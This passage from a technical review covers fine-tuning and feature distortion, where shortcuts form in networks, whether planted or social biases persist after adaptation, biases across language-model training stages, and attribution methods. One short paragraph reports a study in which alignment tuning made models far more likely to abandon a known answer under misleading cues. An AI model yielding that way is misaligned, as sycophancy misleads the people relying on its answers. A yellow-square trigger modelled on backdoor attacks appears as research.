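where B is the pretrained backbone and v is the new head. Each update to B is again built from target inputs, so the representation of any input perpendicular to all of them stays the same. The head, however, applies to every input. Training fits it to the altered features of the target inputs, and it may then be wrong for the unaltered features of other inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

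For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the backbone already computes it, so B = (1, 1). All target inputs have x₂ = 0. Linear probing sets the head weight v to 1, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and the first entry of B, b, until vb = 1. With very small steps, b² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends at b = 1.27 and v = 0.79, with the second entry of B still at 1. The network now fits the target data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

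If the head had started at v = 1, the error on the target data would have been zero and fine-tuning would have changed nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, a common sequence that engineers had not previously used to protect accuracy on unfamiliar data. For the linear model with perfect pretrained features, they prove that fine-tuning from a random head leaves some error on unfamiliar data throughout training, and that probing first removes it. This guarantee is limited because probing alone would be enough with perfect features.

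They then tested the three methods with deep networks on ten distribution shifts. In one, networks trained on sketches had to recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

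On unfamiliar data, fine-tuning fell furthest behind probing in the networks trained on sketches, scoring 55.5% against 79.7%. It did better than probing on only two of the ten shifts, both with test images that closely resembled the training images. Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to explain the results. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%.

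Their direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that familiar images will move more, but in its linear model inputs perpendicular to the target data don't move at all, and here the unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as the familiar ones. The unfamiliar images showed other members of the same animal groups, such as brown bears instead of black bears, so they were probably far from perpendicular. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances more than fifteenfold. The experiments thus support probing first as a remedy more strongly than they support uneven movement as the explanation.

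### What later work has changed

Probing before fine-tuning remains useful. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied models that several participants train together without pooling their data and then adapt individually. Probing first consistently beat the other adaptation methods and reduced distortion. *FACT* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which examples to label for fine-tuning, still uses the linear argument to justify freezing the backbone, but acknowledges that the argument is a simplification.

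*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that probing before fine-tuning only delays distortion when the target task needs a feature the backbone lacks. In the paper's model, the target depends on m + 1 features, each with a correct output weight of 1, and pretraining has supplied m of them. A head fitted to those m features gives them the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, the head has to readjust, and this alters the pretrained features too.

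The experiment used 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. Distortion was measured as the error of a new source-task head fitted to the fine-tuned features. Probing before fine-tuning gave good results in the early epochs, but test performance then deteriorated, and the final distortion was comparable to that of full fine-tuning.

Two other methods learned the new feature and kept the old ones nearly intact, though they needed many more epochs. One uses a much smaller learning rate for the inner layer than for the head, and the other penalises moving the inner layer's weights away from their pretrained values. The first works because, when the head adapts much faster than the inner layer, the direction of an inner unit changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length. Pretraining tends to leave unused units short, so they turn quickly towards the missing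 feature while the long, useful ones hardly move. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples this requires grows with the input dimension but not with m, whereas learning every feature from scratch requires a number that grows with the product of the two.

The initial sizes of the weights also affect which features fine-tuning relies on. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which the weight on each feature is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight. Many combinations of features can fit a small target dataset, and training selects the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on a feature can depend on whether the source task used it. Suppose pretraining began with tiny weights of equal size in both layers and the new head starts at 0.1. By the paper's formula, a weight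 of 1 then adds about 0.23 to the penalty if the feature had a weight of 1 in the source task, and about 2.5 if it had none. Fine-tuning will therefore favour source features that fit the target labels, whether or not they are relevant to the target task.

Other initial weight sizes weaken or remove this preference. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its features, which helped when the target task relied on a subset of the source features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected generalisation in ResNets trained on images and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

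Engineers now face the problem of an untrained head in robotics, where they build vision-language-action models by taking a backbone pretrained on images and text and adding a new component that outputs movements. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that gradients from this component can disturb the backbone, especially when the component starts from random weights. It proposes blocking those gradients and training the backbone separately to predict actions as part of its text output. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the damage as a loss of semantic knowledge and slower training.

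*Wiring Matters* (2026) measured the damage from an added head that predicts affordances, roughly the ways a robot can act on an object. The robot policy succeeded in 96.2% of trials on average when the head's gradients were blocked from the backbone, but in only 85.5% when they were allowed in, which was 7.6 points worse than with no such head. The policy still reached a unique object 100% of the time, so the loss was in using the instruction to choose between alternatives. This is clear evidence that a new head can damage a pretrained ability, although it doesn't test the geometric explanation from the linear model.

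### Where in the network shortcuts form

When fine-tuning teaches a network a shortcut from the target data, the change could be in the backbone, the head or both. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured each part's contribution in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025). They used three kinds of shortcut: a handwritten digit in the corner of a photograph that indicated its class, a background that indicated the type of bird, and a correlation between gender and hair colour in portraits. For each shortcut, they also made a clean dataset in which the cue did not predict the label. They divided each of four architectures into six blocks of layers and fine-tuned them from ImageNet weights.

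Comparing a network trained on clean data with one trained on skewed data gives the total damage but not its location. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore trained hybrids, in which some blocks learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data. To build a hybrid with clean early blocks, they start with two identical networks and repeat three steps:

1. Train the first network on a clean batch.
2. Train the second network on a skewed version of the same batch.
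3. Copy the early blocks of the first network into the second.

The later blocks of the second network gradually adapt to the skewed data, while its early blocks develop as they would on clean data. Swapping the roles of the two datasets reverses this pattern. The method varies only the data each block learns from, whereas retraining some layers afterwards would change other factors too.

For ResNet-18 with the digit shortcut, the error on clean test images was 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. The shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report imply that a hybrid with four clean early blocks and two skewed later ones has an error of about 7.5%. The later blocks can make little use of the digit if the early blocks don't encode it. A hybrid with five skewed blocks and a last layer trained on clean data has an error of about 9.4%, so training only the last layer on clean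 data removes roughly three quarters of the added error.

The features that identify the object must therefore still be largely available in the skewed backbone, and it is mainly the last layer that stops using them. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this forgetting. When nearly all training images carried the shortcut, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of this forgetting, depending on the dataset and architecture.

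The place where the network encodes the shortcut varied much more. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the digit. For gender in portraits, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four architectures. No single block explained the whole effect. These measurements helped predict whether freezing a block or changing its learning rate would reduce the shortcut, but not whether changing its weight decay would. An engineer who freezes layers to protect a network would thus have to choose them for each dataset and architecture. Since the shortcuts here came from the target data, the results do not show where a network stores shortcuts inherited from the source task.

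### When pretraining reduces reliance on a shortcut

Pretraining can also make a network less likely to learn a shortcut from the target data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats on photographs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. In the test set, colour and species were unrelated. The network trained from scratch relied on colour and classified about 77% of light-coloured cats as dogs. When the network started from ImageNet weights, its predictions depended more on the true labels.

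Lim and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns some ways of labelling the images faster than others. A training step on one image also changes the output for images that the network treats as similar, so it quickly learns a labelling that follows those similarities. They measure this as a label's availability. In the network trained from scratch, the shortcut labelling was more available than the true one both early and late in training, while in the pretrained network the true labelling was more available throughout. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had features that separated them.

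The protection did not extend to their other datasets. A pretrained ResNet-18 recognised only 47% of waterbirds photographed against land as waterbirds, and only 40% of blond men as blond. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so having birds in the source data is evidently not enough. Its labels don't group birds into waterbirds and landbirds, which may be why the background remained the easier feature to learn.

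## Whether source biases persist after adaptation

The linear argument shows that a sensitivity can survive fine-tuning, but not how much of it a deep network will keep. Salman and colleagues measured this by planting a bias in the source data and looking for it after adaptation. Some later researchers reached more optimistic conclusions and others more pessimistic ones, partly because they used "bias transfer" for different measurements.

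### A yellow square on the dogs

The researchers pasted a small yellow square onto some of the photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged, so a network trained on them can use the square to predict a dog. They then adapted this network, a ResNet-18, to other image tasks whose training data contained no yellow squares. The design borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data to control the finished model.

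They measured the bias by the attack success rate,

P(the prediction is wrong with the square | it was right without it)

If a classifier gets 800 test photographs right and adding the square makes 200 of those predictions wrong, the rate is 25%. Any network might make some of these errors, since the square covers part of the picture. Salman and colleagues therefore compared each network with one whose source data had no squares. The difference between the two rates is the part inherited from the source data.

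Networks with a frozen backbone inherited the bias across a range of target datasets. Full fine-tuning weakened the bias but did not remove it. Including the square in more source photographs made the source network more sensitive to it, but made no consistent difference to the adapted network. Even a small share of photographs with the square was enough for the bias to transfer.

The researchers also added the square to target photographs at random, so that it predicted nothing. Full fine-tuning on these balanced data corrected the bias, but linear probing did not fully remove it. This makes sense because a linear head cannot change the representation it receives. If the square shifts a photograph's representation from h to h + d, it shifts the class scores by Wd, where W is the head's weight matrix. The head ignores the square only if this shift is the same for every class. When d is the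 same for all photographs, the head can do this by ignoring one direction of the representation. In a deep network d varies from one photograph to the next, so the head may have to ignore many directions, including some that it needs to tell the target classes apart. Full fine-tuning can also change the representation to make d smaller.

Other work suggests that a new head can be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks trained on data with a spurious correlation and retrained only the last layer on a small dataset without it. This greatly reduced the networks' reliance on the spurious feature. As in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the backbones often still contained the relevant features, but the old head underused them. However, the task stayed the same, so training on the source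 labels had already produced the features the new head needed, which isn't guaranteed when the task changes. Even when the task stays the same, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy for the worst-affected group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

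### People, faces and tennis balls

Salman and colleagues repeated the test with naturally occurring features, since few datasets contain yellow squares in the corner. In one experiment, the source task was to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. The target data were 485 photographs of each animal, all without people. After either linear probing or full fine-tuning, the presence of people still strongly affected the network's predictions. A source network trained on photographs without people was also slightly sensitive to them, perhaps because of other objects in the pictures, so the evidence for a persistent bias is again the difference between the two networks.

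In a second experiment, the task was to tell old faces from young ones in celebrity portraits. The skewed source data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The researchers adapted the network to three target datasets of 10,000 portraits each, in which women made up 100%, 80% or 50% of the faces. Each gender had as many old faces as young ones, so gender was useless for predicting age. With all three datasets and both adaptation methods, the adapted network still depended more on gender than one pretrained on balanced source data. Unlike in the yellow square experiment, full fine-tuning on balanced target data did not remove the bias.

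In both experiments the researchers had exaggerated the bias by selecting the source images, but their last test used ordinary ImageNet weights. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and pasting a yellow disc or a chain-like pattern onto any photograph makes an ImageNet network more likely to predict the matching class. The researchers adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, then pasted the same patterns onto the test images and counted how often the model predicted each CIFAR-10 class.

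The pretrained networks' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether the researchers had trained only the head or all the weights. The predictions of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 remained almost evenly distributed. The fence pattern had similar effects on networks adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes, as did the disc on networks adapted to aircraft, birds and scenes.

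An engineer who examined only CIFAR-10 would have no reason to test for tennis balls. The comparison with training from scratch is good evidence that the sensitivity came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the tennis-ball class in particular caused it, because a pretrained network has many features that a strange pattern could activate. Testing overlays unrelated to any ImageNet class would help separate these explanations.

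### Overwriting the bias with target data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned all the layers of ResNet-50 networks to detect attributes such as earrings in celebrity portraits. One network had first learned to classify faces as men or women, which should make gender features prominent. Three control networks had learned to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They measured bias as the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

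With 1,024 target portraits, the gender-trained network was no more biased than the most biased control on seven of the 11 attributes. It was more biased than every control on the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The source bias was more likely to matter when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, when it was harder to recognise than gender, and when there were few target images.

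More target images usually closed the gap between the gender-trained and control networks. This took about 512 portraits for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The closing gap is the study's most direct evidence of overwriting, because the networks differ only in their source task. But on photographs whose objects strongly predicted a person's gender, increasing the target set from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that keeping the correlation helped the network on these data.

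They propose changing the make-up of the target data as a remedy. For the attribute "bags under the eyes", they started with data in which women made up 20% of the people with the attribute, then raised this share in the training data and left the test data unchanged. The table shows the results for a network that started from MoCo, a model pretrained without labels.

| Women among training portraits with the attribute | AUROC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
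|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The first step cut the bias by about two fifths without reducing accuracy. When the researchers reweighted existing portraits instead of collecting new ones, the same step reduced the bias less, from −0.45 to −0.34. With only 128 portraits, larger changes were needed.

The remedy clearly works on the network's outputs, but the table doesn't show that fine-tuning erased any inherited bias. Much of the −0.46 could have come from the original target data, which had their own correlation with gender. Changing the data weakens that correlation, and the new examples could also offset an inherited sensitivity without removing it. Whether the sensitivity was offset or removed may matter little if the network is used only on similar portraits, but it matters more for images that lack the offsetting feature.

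The researchers also studied another bias, poor performance on objects that are underrepresented in the source data. They fine-tuned networks on 128 photographs of household objects, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, and tested the networks on that collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on more diverse images scored 13.1%. Raising the diverse share of the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20%, about 13 more photographs, increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Here fine-tuning had to supply missing knowledge, which may be easier than removing a sensitivity.

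Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. This explains only part of the difference, since the sensitivity to people and to tennis balls persisted after full fine-tuning. A more important difference is that Wang and Russakovsky's target portraits included both men and women, so training could correct a dependence on gender. The photographs of cats and dogs contained no people, so the network could not learn from them that people were irrelevant.

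### Ten CLIP models

Engineers often use CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, as the frozen visual backbone of a larger system. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) examined whether more biased CLIP models lead to more biased systems. They selected ten models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same frozen language model through a small network. They trained only this network, on captioning images and answering questions about them.

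They then ranked the ten models by bias before and after this training. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across 28 combinations of bias measures and protected attributes, most correlations were weak and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06.

These results don't rule out a moderate relationship. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The bias of the original models was also hard to measure reliably. One model was the fourth least gender-biased on the whole dataset but the most biased on photographs containing guitars.

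Ramos and colleagues propose that training makes the systems alike. The language model is fixed, so every connector has to learn to translate its CLIP model's output into the same representation. To test this, they measured the similarity between each system's representations of every pair of images and compared these values between systems. The average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because agreement was already high before training, and two representations can agree on nearly all pairs of images but still differ in the direction that encodes gender.

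A low rank correlation also doesn't mean that the bias is gone. Suppose three source models have biases of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and the adapted models have biases of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The order has reversed, so the rank correlation is −1, although each model has kept at least 80% of its bias. If adaptation had instead reduced the biases to 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034, the correlation would be 1, although each model would have kept only 10% of its bias.

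The yellow square is a real example. It affected adapted networks at every frequency in the source data that Salman and colleagues tried, but they found no correlation between that frequency and the strength of the effect. Pretraining can therefore cause biases in adapted models even if ranking source models by bias is a poor way to choose between them.

### Language models under fine-tuning and prompting

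The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that social biases pass from pretrained language models to the systems built on them. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found little support for it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier recognised male surgeons better than female ones. Training from random weights instead produced nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Removing gender associations from the pretrained model also had little effect, and male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation recognised.

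These results suggest that the bias comes mainly from the target data. However, giving each occupation equal numbers of male and female biographies did little to reduce the pretrained model's bias, although a similar change did reduce bias with Wang and Russakovsky's portraits. Equal numbers do not change how people write about male and female surgeons, so words that hint at gender can still affect the prediction.

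Users can also adapt a language model by prompting it, without changing its weights. More of the original bias should persist in this case, and Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that it does. They gave four language models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. The correlation between these values in the model's ordinary text predictions and in its answers to multiple-choice prompts was at least 0.94 for every model. For other attributes, it ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

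The correlation doesn't measure how much bias remains. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation was still 0.94. The pattern of stereotypes remained, at less than half its original strength. Sivakumar and colleagues describe their results as correlations and make no causal claim.

Prompts written to remove bias had mixed results. One method, which first replaces the occupations with neutral placeholders, reduced the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 28% to 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. Prompts that asserted the opposite stereotypes, for instance that all drummers are women, reversed the pattern in three of the four models.

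### What instruction tuning adds

Most language models that people use have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the instruction data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 12 models in total.

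They then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases. One of these is the framing effect, in which a decision changes when a "90% survival rate" is restated as a "10% mortality rate". Each test compares a neutral prompt with one designed to trigger the bias and gives a score from −1 to 1. A model's 32 scores form a vector. They used the silhouette score to measure how well these vectors cluster by pretrained model and by instruction dataset, where 1 means perfectly separated clusters and 0 means heavily overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014.

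Pretraining therefore mattered more than the instruction data, although 0.104 still means considerable overlap. "Pretraining" here includes architecture and size as well as training data, because the two pretrained models differ in all three. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have favoured persistence, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

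Pretraining appears to have affected the direction in which instruction tuning would push each model, even though the pretrained models showed almost no bias on one test of whether a conclusion's believability sways logical judgement. They scored 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, while their original instruction-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

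Reward models depend on the pretrained model in a similar way. Developers build them by fine-tuning a language model to score answers according to human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it was already present in the probabilities that the underlying pretrained models gave these words.

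Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its successive training stages. By "bias" they mean the repeated choice of one answer where many would do, for example always naming the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly. They asked each of 4,442 such questions 30 times directly and then placed it in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their measure of depth is

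depth = D × F

where D is the share of direct answers that give the most common choice, and F is the share of scenario answers that give the same choice. A bias counts as deep if D is above 0.65 and the depth is above 0.40, and as shallow if only D passes its threshold.

| Training stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
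| After final reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the growth was thus in answers that depended on the wording of the question. Deeper biases were also more likely to match the pretrained model's favourite answer. Among the questions on which the fine-tuned model repeated itself, 20.7% of biases matched at depths of up to 0.1, compared with 62.3% at depths above 0.8. Some of these matches may arise because certain answers are common in both sets of training data.

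Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their training results support this only when reductions are measured in percentage points. Further training on varied answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 points and shallow ones by 10.3, which are nearly equal shares of the initial biases (42% and 41%). Their results with a prompt written to encourage variety do support the conclusion, since the prompt removed 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones.

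Other biases come mostly from later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that six of seven pretrained models were almost neutral between countries, and that strong preferences appeared after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that the rate at which misleading cues made a model abandon an answer it knew rose from 5.3% in the pretrained model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Pretrained models already had the internal direction associated with this behaviour, but later training made it three to five times stronger.

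A single model can have biases from both pretraining and adaptation. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), post-training made a model more likely, across occupations, to assume that a person was a woman, with odds up to 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. The differences between occupations still followed the pretrained model's stereotypes.

### How far the results conflict

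Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers trained and measured, and in what the target data contained. The table compares the studies of vision models and of prompting on these points.

| Study | What adaptation trained | Was the feature in the target data? | How they measured bias | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, square | Head or all weights | No | Effect of adding the square | Yes, less with all weights |
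| Same, balanced data | Head | Yes, at random | Same | Partly |
| Same, balanced data | All weights | Yes, at random | Same | No |
| Wang and Russakovsky, portraits | All weights | Yes | Gap between networks with different source tasks | Often not, given enough images |
| Ramos and colleagues | A connector | Yes | Rank correlation across ten models | No clear relationship |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Nothing | No target training | Correlation across occupations within a model | Yes |

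Results on how a feature affects predictions are largely consistent. A model can remain sensitive to a feature after either adaptation method if the target data lack that feature. Full fine-tuning can often correct the sensitivity if the target data provide evidence that the feature is irrelevant, but the feature's presence alone is not enough. In a chest X-ray model described in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a reliance on text annotations survived full fine-tuning in 121 of 123 images because the annotations were also correlated with disease in the target data.

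Ramos and colleagues calculated their correlation across models, while Sivakumar and colleagues calculated theirs across occupations within each model. If ten language models all associated nurses with women and surgeons with men before and after adaptation, the correlation across occupations could be high in every model, even if adaptation completely reordered the models from most to least biased. Neither correlation shows whether pretraining caused the final bias, because similar stereotypes in the target data could have produced it.

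The experiments on faces do conflict. With balanced data and full fine-tuning, Salman and colleagues' network still depended on gender after training on 10,000 portraits, while Wang and Russakovsky's networks converged with about 4,096 or fewer on the two attributes for which they reported the full curve. One possible reason is that Salman and colleagues used the same task, telling old faces from young ones, as both source and target. Their network could already do much of the target task, so its errors, and therefore the changes to its weights, were probably small. Their training was also short, with only about 200 weight updates (20 passes through 10,000 portraits in batches of 1,024). Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, which may have allowed larger changes. Training longer on the same balanced portraits would show whether the remaining bias was merely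 slow to disappear.

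## How attribution methods trace a transferred prediction to its input

Salman and colleagues could test for yellow squares and tennis balls because they already suspected them. An engineer who downloads a backbone usually doesn't know which features to test. An attribution map scores every input feature, so it can reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for.

Most methods require the scores a₁ to a_d of the d input features to add up to a known total, a property called completeness. Often this total is the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for a baseline x′:

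a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is usually the score for one class, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this is one equation with d unknowns, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Each method adds its own requirements, which determine what its map means.

### Integrated gradients

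The gradient of the score with respect to an input feature seems a natural measure of the feature's importance, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

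Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, attributions sum to the change in the output, a property called completeness, because adding up the gradients along a path recovers the total change. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and users can check the result by comparing the total attribution with f(x) − f(x′).

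The method needs access to gradients and a baseline that represents the absence of information, which for images is often a black picture. The attributions depend on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines.

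Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples to this claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets, though the user still has to choose the baseline.

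### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount that reaches a neuron its relevance, and require the total to stay the same in every layer. (This "relevance" is a share of the score and has nothing to do with whether the target task depends on a feature.) If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, a common rule gives neuron i in the layer below

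Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to k. Each neuron below thus receives a share proportional to what it contributed. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2. Repeating this down to the pixels produces the map.

The method needs the network's weights and activations, and a rule for every layer. More than one rule can keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues describe one for a linear classifier that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it. The rule above becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. The map can also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same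 function but for which this method produces different maps.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution to feature i is

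φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in random order and averaging the change that occurs when i appears.

SHAP can disagree with integrated gradients even with the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the path from baseline to input. SHAP assigns 0.5 to each, because it averages over both orders of changing the numbers from their baseline values to their input values, and whichever number is changed second raises the minimum from 0 to 1.

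Shapley attribution needs only the model's outputs, but computing it exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and twenty features have about a million subsets. For images, users therefore usually group pixels into regions and evaluate only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the attributions from such a sample by weighted linear regression.

SHAP users must also choose how to replace features treated as unknown. They can draw values independently of the known features, or draw values that are likely given the known ones. This choice affects whether SHAP measures the model's use of a feature. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. At the input (1, 1), independent replacement gives attributions of 1 and 0. Conditional replacement gives 0.55 and 0.45, because knowing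 x₂ helps to predict x₁ and therefore the output. Independent replacement is better for finding out whether a transferred model uses a feature, although it can present the model with combinations of features that never occur in real data.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of regions from a late convolutional layer. Each channel of such a layer responds to some pattern and records the strength of its response at every position on a grid. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first measure how much each channel matters for a class by averaging the gradient of the class score over the grid's Z positions:

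αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂(score)/∂Aₖ(position)

Then they add up the channels' activation maps Aₖ with these weights and set negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. The values don't add up to the score, and they leave out evidence against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They had fine-tuned it to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search but scored only 82% in a later test, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the class sizes the same, the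 retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

The map showed that the face mattered but not why, since the model could have been responding to a surgical mask. Gender became the likely explanation only after the counts and the retraining. The improvement also suggests that the shortcut came mainly from the target data rather than ImageNet, which the maps could not have shown.

The table sets out what each method needs and what question it answers.

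| Method | What it needs | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline | How much does each feature contribute as the input changes steadily from the baseline to x? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, activations and a rule for each layer | How does the score divide among the inputs if every neuron passes it back by the rule? |
| SHAP | Model outputs and a definition of "unknown" | How much does revealing this feature change the output, averaged over all orders? |
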